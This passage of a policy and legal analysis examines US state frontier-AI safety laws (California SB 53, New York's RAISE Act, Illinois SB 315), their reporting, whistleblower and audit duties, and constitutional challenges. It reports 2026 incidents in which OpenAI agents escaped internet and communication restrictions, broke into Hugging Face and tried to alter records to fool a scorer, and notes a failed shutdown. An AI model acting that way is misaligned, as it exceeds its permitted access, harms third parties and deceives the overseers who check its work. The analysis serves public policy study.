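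In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model there. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither state can refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is unsafe, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### How the duties could prevent harm

A safety framework can help by making a company decide what it would do about a dangerous ability before it is under pressure to launch a model. The laws require the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models' weights and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. If the company ignores its framework, the attorney general can sue.

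Publication makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly. A company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can still weaken the framework, but customers, journalists and legislators would know what had changed.

Incident reports could let officials warn other companies and notice when several developers have the same problem. Reporting deadlines matter because AI systems work quickly. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace of 15.4 hours per break-in on the AI Security Institute's hardest test, one copy working without a break could complete four attacks in the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow for a report, and 23 in the 15 days that California allows. Many copies can run at once, so a warning based on a report filed even within 72 hours may come too late to help the next victim.

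Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. California gives the employees it covers strong help in court. For example, if an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

California's AI law protects only whistleblowers who are employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. SB 1047 would have also protected contractors and unpaid advisers.

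Employees outside that group can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. Their protection is weaker when a danger doesn't break any law, which is likely to be common because SB 53 doesn't forbid dangerous models. Illinois offers stronger protection because its general whistleblower law already covers any employee who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 adds protection for reporting violations of the new act.

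An audit could catch a company that falsely says it ran a test. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any important departure from the law's requirements. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, so the results can affect its reputation as well as its legal position.

### Companies write the rules that bind them

A framework has to cover certain subjects, but the company decides how strict to be on each, so it has a reason to promise less. A developer that promises ten safety tests and runs nine has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while a rival that promises five and runs five has complied despite doing much less testing.

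Publicity may push the other way, since no company wants the weakest framework in the industry. New York's requirement for detail may help too, because it is easier to show that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one. But none of the laws sets a minimum number of tests or a maximum level of risk.

Illinois's audits don't fix this. Suppose a company commits in its framework to ask a model 100 questions about making a biological weapon and to release the model if it answers fewer than 90 correctly. An auditor can confirm that the company asked all 100 and that the model got 80 right. The law doesn't require the auditor to say whether a model that gets 80 right is safe to release.

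The law has rules meant to make the auditors independent. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, which is why Bullock wanted a federal agency to license auditors.

Two newer mechanisms would assess the danger itself. One is the Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months. The other is California's SB 813, which Newsom recently signed. It sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

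The penalties are tiny for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.002% of $50 billion in revenue, roughly what OpenAI now earns in a year. Even if each of the three states proved ten violations and won the maximum every time, a company with that revenue would owe $10 million in California and $28 million in each of the other two states. The total of $66 million would be 0.13% of its annual revenue.

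A penalty that small won't stop a company from releasing a model early if a month's delay would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. It may be enough to make companies meet cheaper duties, such as filing a report on time. If a court found that a company had misled the public about catastrophic risk, the damage to its reputation with customers and investors could also hurt it far more than the fine, especially now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

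### Would the 2026 break-ins have to be reported?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 315 had just become law but wasn't yet in force. SB 53's reporting rules were in force, and they define a critical safety incident in almost the same words as SB 315. An event can qualify in four ways.

| What the law counts as a critical safety incident | How OpenAI's July attack compares |
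|---|---|
| **Weights:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, that leads to death or injury | No known death or injury |
| **Catastrophe:** harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no known harm on the required scale |
| **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury | The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but no known death or injury |
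| **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The damage was too small to meet the catastrophe test. If Hugging Face had spent $50 million on repairs, that would have been only a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold.

Whether the agents' conduct counts as deception is the hardest question to decide. They got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and communication, but that doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. Some also tried to alter records, and their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. A lawyer could argue either that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring or that it only graded the test.

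The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it was testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive the company. But the attack would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that knowingly attack a real company seem like fair evidence of that, although OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is very different from killing 50 people.

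California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so no report was due (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Illinois would presumably reach the same conclusion on the same facts, unless its officials read the deception clause more broadly.

The loss-of-control test would have applied if the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and one patient had died as a result. The argument for deception would have been much stronger if they had sent false logs to OpenAI's security staff to hide the attack. Anthropic's four cases are further from qualifying, because the company found no attempt at concealment and nobody is known to have been hurt.

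The older bills defined an incident more broadly. Under both SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, an event could qualify if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or if important controls failed. The event also had to demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm. The July attack fits both descriptions, so the only real dispute would have been whether it demonstrated that risk. If it did, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it. Pho reported that Wiener says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

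Under the narrower definition, stealing a model's weights isn't by itself a critical safety incident in any of the three states. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have to report it only after someone was hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe. The older bills counted such a theft as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

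SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. It includes unauthorised access to weights that causes property damage, even if nobody is injured, and it applies to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. Suppose criminals stole a model and used it to take $100 million from banks. An employee who worked on preventing such thefts would be in the protected group, but the company wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

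California might also learn about an attack like July's from the summaries that large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries cover any assessment the developers make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If OpenAI assessed what the July attack meant for that risk, the state should receive a summary. But a summary that arrives weeks later is too late to serve as a warning, and the company decides what to assess.

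### What SB 53 has produced so far

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. On that view, the law should be judged partly on whether the government has learned something it wouldn't otherwise have known. The law's supporters don't claim that publishing documents makes a model safe.

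It is difficult for outsiders to check whether the state laws reduce the danger. Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state must produce combined figures on incidents, with companies' names removed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first incident report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029.

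Published frameworks are easier to find, but they are weak evidence that the law has changed anything. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. The law may have made the frameworks more consistent and kept companies from abandoning them, but that is a smaller effect than creating them.

The reporting rules did badly in their clearest test, in the summer of 2026. The public learned about the July attack because OpenAI disclosed it, and the state then said that SB 53 hadn't required a report. Anthropic also found and announced its own cases. Both companies disclosed more than the law required, but a less open company could have kept a similar incident secret.

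California's November lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the state is willing to act. The lawsuit isn't by itself evidence that SB 53 works, because the law leaves in place the state's other legal powers, which it can also use to sue.

The incidents did lead people to call for a stronger law. In August OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, two years after vetoing tougher ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

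Two months later the state published its recommendations. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four main changes:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and release.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- They would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
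- The state could limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

State standards would deal with the problem of companies writing their own rules. But California would need people who know enough to set those standards, a difficulty Ball and Rozenshtein raised about SB 1047.

The verified shutdown plans may be more useful than the power to order a shutdown. The automatic shutdown failed during OpenAI's September breach, and requiring the company to prove in advance that it worked might have prevented the failure. The breach lasted only a few hours, so an order from California officials would probably have arrived too late. An order would be more useful if a danger lasted days or a company refused to stop.

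These are recommendations, not law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide what happens to them.

Ziosi and colleagues also want California to get better information about serious incidents, strengthen independent testing and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They still consider SB 53 a critical first step. Their report draws on a lot of expertise but is not entirely independent of the people it discusses. One of its writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, was on its advisory group.

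### What evidence would show an effect

Because catastrophes are rare, researchers would have to study more common failures, such as skipped tests, escapes from test environments and delays in fixing known problems.

The number of incident reports would be misleading on its own. If companies had ten serious incidents a year before a law and reported two to the government, then had eight and reported six after it, reports would triple even though incidents fell by a fifth. To tell whether incidents have fallen, someone has to search the companies' records for unreported incidents, as Anthropic did with its own records after the July attack. Illinois's auditors could do some of this from 2028, since the state's law gives them access to the documents they need.

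Researchers would also need a comparison, but there is no similar group of companies outside the law, because all the largest developers with customers in California have had to follow SB 53 since January 2026. Researchers could compare each company's behaviour before and after that date, but models became much more capable over the same period. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish safety frameworks, so they could serve as a comparison group, though there are few of them and their models may be less dangerous.

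Individual cases could be more convincing than statistics. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a promised test, and the company then ran the test, discovered a dangerous ability and fixed the model before release, that would be good evidence that the audit had reduced a real risk. An employee's report that led a company to delay a dangerous model would be similar evidence for whistleblower protection.

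The evidence could also show that the laws do harm. If companies' frameworks become shorter and vaguer once states start enforcing them, promising fewer tests and setting fewer conditions for stopping, the threat of penalties might be discouraging the commitments it was meant to protect. Anyone can check by comparing successive versions, because the laws require companies to publish and explain each important change.

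## Whether states may lawfully regulate AI developers

Courts could block even a state law that works well. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal officials to look for ways to defeat state AI laws, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over theirs. Nobody appears to have challenged a frontier safety law yet, but some of the arguments in these cases could also be used against SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

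### Why the president can't cancel a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. Under the Supremacy Clause, only the Constitution, treaties and federal laws override state law. A federal agency's regulations can too, but only if Congress has authorized the agency to make them. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court stopped him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

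The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. The president would not need that bill if the order could preempt those laws on its own. In the meantime, the order assigns tasks to several agencies.

| Tool | What the order required | Position in early December 2026 |
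|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a group that would challenge state AI laws | The group exists, and the department has backed xAI against two states |
| List of burdensome laws | The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish it | The department does not appear to have published one |
| Broadband grants | States with laws on the list would lose some federal money | No state appears to have lost any |
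| Reporting standard | The Federal Communications Commission would consider one within 90 days of the list | The deadline depends on the list |
| Statement on deception | The Federal Trade Commission had until 11 March 2026 to issue it | The commission proposed one in July |
| Legislation | White House advisers would draft a recommendation | The White House sent Congress its framework in March, but Congress has not acted on it |

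The missing list matters because the broadband penalty applies only to states whose laws are on it. A state could also challenge the penalty. Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states, and in 1987 the Supreme Court let it withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But the conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and a state could argue that Congress never made broadband grants depend on AI laws. The order's rationale is that AI applications need fast networks, so fragmented AI rules threaten the broadband programme. That connection seems weak, and the order limits the penalty to what federal law allows.

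### The Federal Trade Commission's July proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) based its proposal on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive its customers if it steers a model's answers in ways they wouldn't expect, even if it does so to obey a state law. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

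A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, but it doesn't bind the courts. The conflict is also easy to avoid. The FTC accepts that a company may be able to prevent deception by telling customers truthfully what its model aims to do, and a company that did so could often obey both state and federal law. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), in Tech Policy Press, says the statement makes no meaningful case for implied preemption. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted that the plan would work.

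The commission took comments on the proposal until 31 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version. The proposal would barely affect the frontier laws, because those laws don't regulate what models may output.

### The suits against Colorado and Minnesota

xAI sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026). The Justice Department supported the suit, Westword reported.

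The law's duty to prevent discrimination covered both unequal treatment of protected groups and unequal effects on them, but the law exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that these provisions violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by pressing companies to consider race and sex, and by allowing some discrimination while forbidding the rest. A defender of the law could reply that checking a system for unequal results differs from treating applicants unequally, and that federal employment law has long restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects.

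The equal-protection argument mainly targeted the duty that Colorado dropped when it replaced the law in May, so the case is now unlikely to produce a ruling on that argument. The argument would be of little use against SB 53, which has no rules about how models treat different groups. But the FTC still used Colorado's revised law as its main example in July.

The department next backed xAI against Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department cited the December order in its filing and warned that excessive state measures could harm national security. It also complained that Minnesota's definition was broader than the federal one and could cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

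A trial judge refused to block the Minnesota law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A federal appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported in October. A company can get a state law suspended before any court decides whether it is constitutional.

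The frontier laws may have avoided a challenge because they cost large developers little and because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois one. Two of the three don't take effect until January 2027. But the December order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information, and opponents could easily argue that SB 53 is one.

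### Whether SB 53 interferes with trade between states

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that this also limits what states can do when Congress hasn't acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The December order's objection that state laws sometimes "regulate beyond State borders" relies on this doctrine.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The Supreme Court still rejected their challenge.

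**Discrimination** is the weakest of the three arguments against SB 53. The Court said that the core of the doctrine is a rule against protecting local businesses from competitors in other states. In 1978, for example, it struck down a New Jersey law that kept other states' rubbish out of New Jersey's landfills. SB 53 imposes the same duties on a developer in San Francisco as on one in Seattle, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian. Its $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups in Texas as well as those in California, though an opponent could point to the benefit for California's.

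**Effects outside the state.** The pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Many ordinary state laws affect people in other states, and the older cases the producers cited had involved states trying to favour their own residents. The Court left room for challenges to state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

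Opponents would have their strongest case against SB 53's rules on internal use. If a company trained a model in Texas and let only its Texan staff use it, California would still expect a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, even though nobody had sold the model to a Californian. California could reply that it is regulating a company that does business in the state, and that a stolen or escaped model could harm Californians wherever it came from. *Ross* makes the state's position much stronger for models that Californians can use, but whether it can regulate internal models is still debatable.

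**Burdens and benefits.** Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state, which would have meant building a packing plant for about $200,000 even though the company already had one nearby in California. The Court held that Arizona's interest in having the fruit labeled as Arizona-grown did not justify that burden.

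The justices disagreed about this test in *Ross*. The producers had said that compliance would raise production costs by about 9%, and five justices thought they had plausibly described a substantial burden. But the challenge failed because one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh that cost against the moral benefit of treating pigs humanely. Six justices nevertheless kept the balancing test for future cases.

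Opponents of SB 53 could rely on a 1981 case about trucks. Iowa had banned 65-foot double trailers from its highways for safety reasons, so trucking companies had to drive around the state or use smaller trucks. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, partly because the evidence showed that the longer trucks were about as safe as the shorter ones. Opponents could similarly argue that nobody has shown that published safety frameworks prevent disasters.

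California's best answer is that SB 53 doesn't keep any model out of the state or require a company to build a different one. Even on a high estimate, the paperwork would cost the smallest companies subject to all of the law's duties less than 0.5% of revenue. Courts also tend to give states more leeway to regulate safety, and don't usually require proof that a precaution has already worked. California would probably win on this point.

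A state would have more trouble defending the rules that state agencies recommended in November. If California ordered a company to shut down a model, people in every state might lose access to it. Conflicting state rules on training, which Frazier warned about, could also place a clearly excessive burden on interstate commerce. Congress could remove these objections because it can permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. For example, it could set federal minimum standards and clearly authorise states to adopt stricter ones.

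### Whether a state can make companies publish information

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the result of a case often depends on which of three tests the judge applies.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
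|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The usual test when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as information that helps people choose a product | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

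Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny but usually uphold them under *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. Judges disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies only to rules that prevent deception.

xAI's suit against California is testing these rules on AI. Since January 2026, a state law called AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. It covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed it. xAI sued days before the law took effect. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property.

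On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He decided it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

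xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI says even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the company hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the trial judge has paused the rest of the case.

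A broad ruling for xAI could threaten all three frontier laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Such a ruling would also make a federal disclosure law harder to defend, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. It would greatly help companies that want no disclosure rules, but it would not bring a single national rule any closer. A ruling based only on vagueness or trade secrets would matter less for the frontier laws.

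In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, urged the court to apply a relaxed standard to transparency laws that help the public get accurate information about commercial products. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low", but that the consequences could be severe.

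### What a climate case could mean for SB 53

Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that make large companies publish information about climate change. The decision is probably the best guide so far to how the court might treat SB 53.

The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated those reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But it applied strict scrutiny to a rule on emissions by suppliers and customers, and to a separate law requiring reports on the financial risks of climate change, and found that both probably violated the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required predictions about an uncertain future and value judgments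 on a politically contested subject.

SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. A developer states a fact when it reports an injury caused by the theft of its model's weights, or when it says that outside evaluators tested a model. A summary of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate reports, because the developer has to judge how likely its model is to contribute to a disaster that has never happened. Experts disagree about that risk, and the state chose which categories of harm the developer must consider.

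An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling adds to the difficulty. The court blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. It objected that the law made companies give opinions about harmful content.

California can argue that SB 53 requires companies to report on their own products, not on other people's speech or future climate policy. A developer writes its safety framework in its own words and may conclude that its model poses hardly any catastrophic risk. Business customers also have a practical reason to know whether a model has dangerous abilities or weak security. These are good arguments for treating the reports as commercial speech, but given the climate ruling, judges may not accept them.

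If a court struck down SB 53's requirement for risk summaries, the rest of the law could survive. Its whistleblower protections and its requirement that a company keep its promises regulate what the company does more than what it says. A court would have to decide whether those parts could remain in force without the summaries requirement, and the trial court must now answer a similar question about the emissions law.

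The climate decision is also preliminary. It settles only whether California can enforce the laws while the case continues, and either side may ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). It also would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to different circuits. Unless the Supreme Court ruled on the question, courts could strike down a duty to publish risk assessments in California and uphold it in the other two states.

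### Why a bare ban on state laws could fail too

Congress can override state AI laws, but it can't order state legislatures not to pass them. The Supreme Court applied this limit, known as the anti-commandeering rule, in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law had barred most states from authorising sports betting, though it didn't make such betting a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to legalise sports betting, and the Court struck down the federal law, saying that the Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies but not command state governments.

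Ordinary preemption is still lawful because it regulates private parties. The Court cited the Airline Deregulation Act as an example, which reads like an order to the states but in effect gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes.

Supporters of a moratorium could argue that it would likewise give developers a federal right to build AI free from state rules. Opponents would reply that Congress deliberately chose competition among airlines after regulating fares for forty years, whereas a moratorium alone would set no federal policy on AI. *Murphy* seems to favour the opponents, although the Supreme Court has not applied it to a moratorium on regulating an industry.

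The Senate's 2025 version partly avoided the problem by offering states broadband money in return for suspending their laws. States could refuse the offer, so the legal dispute would have been about whether the condition was clear and related to broadband, and whether states would lose so much money by refusing that it amounted to coercion.

The FRONTIER Act has a stronger legal basis because it places duties directly on developers and bars states from regulating the same matters. Congress could also choose lighter rules, or free developers from some duties altogether, if it wrote that choice into federal law as a right companies could enforce.
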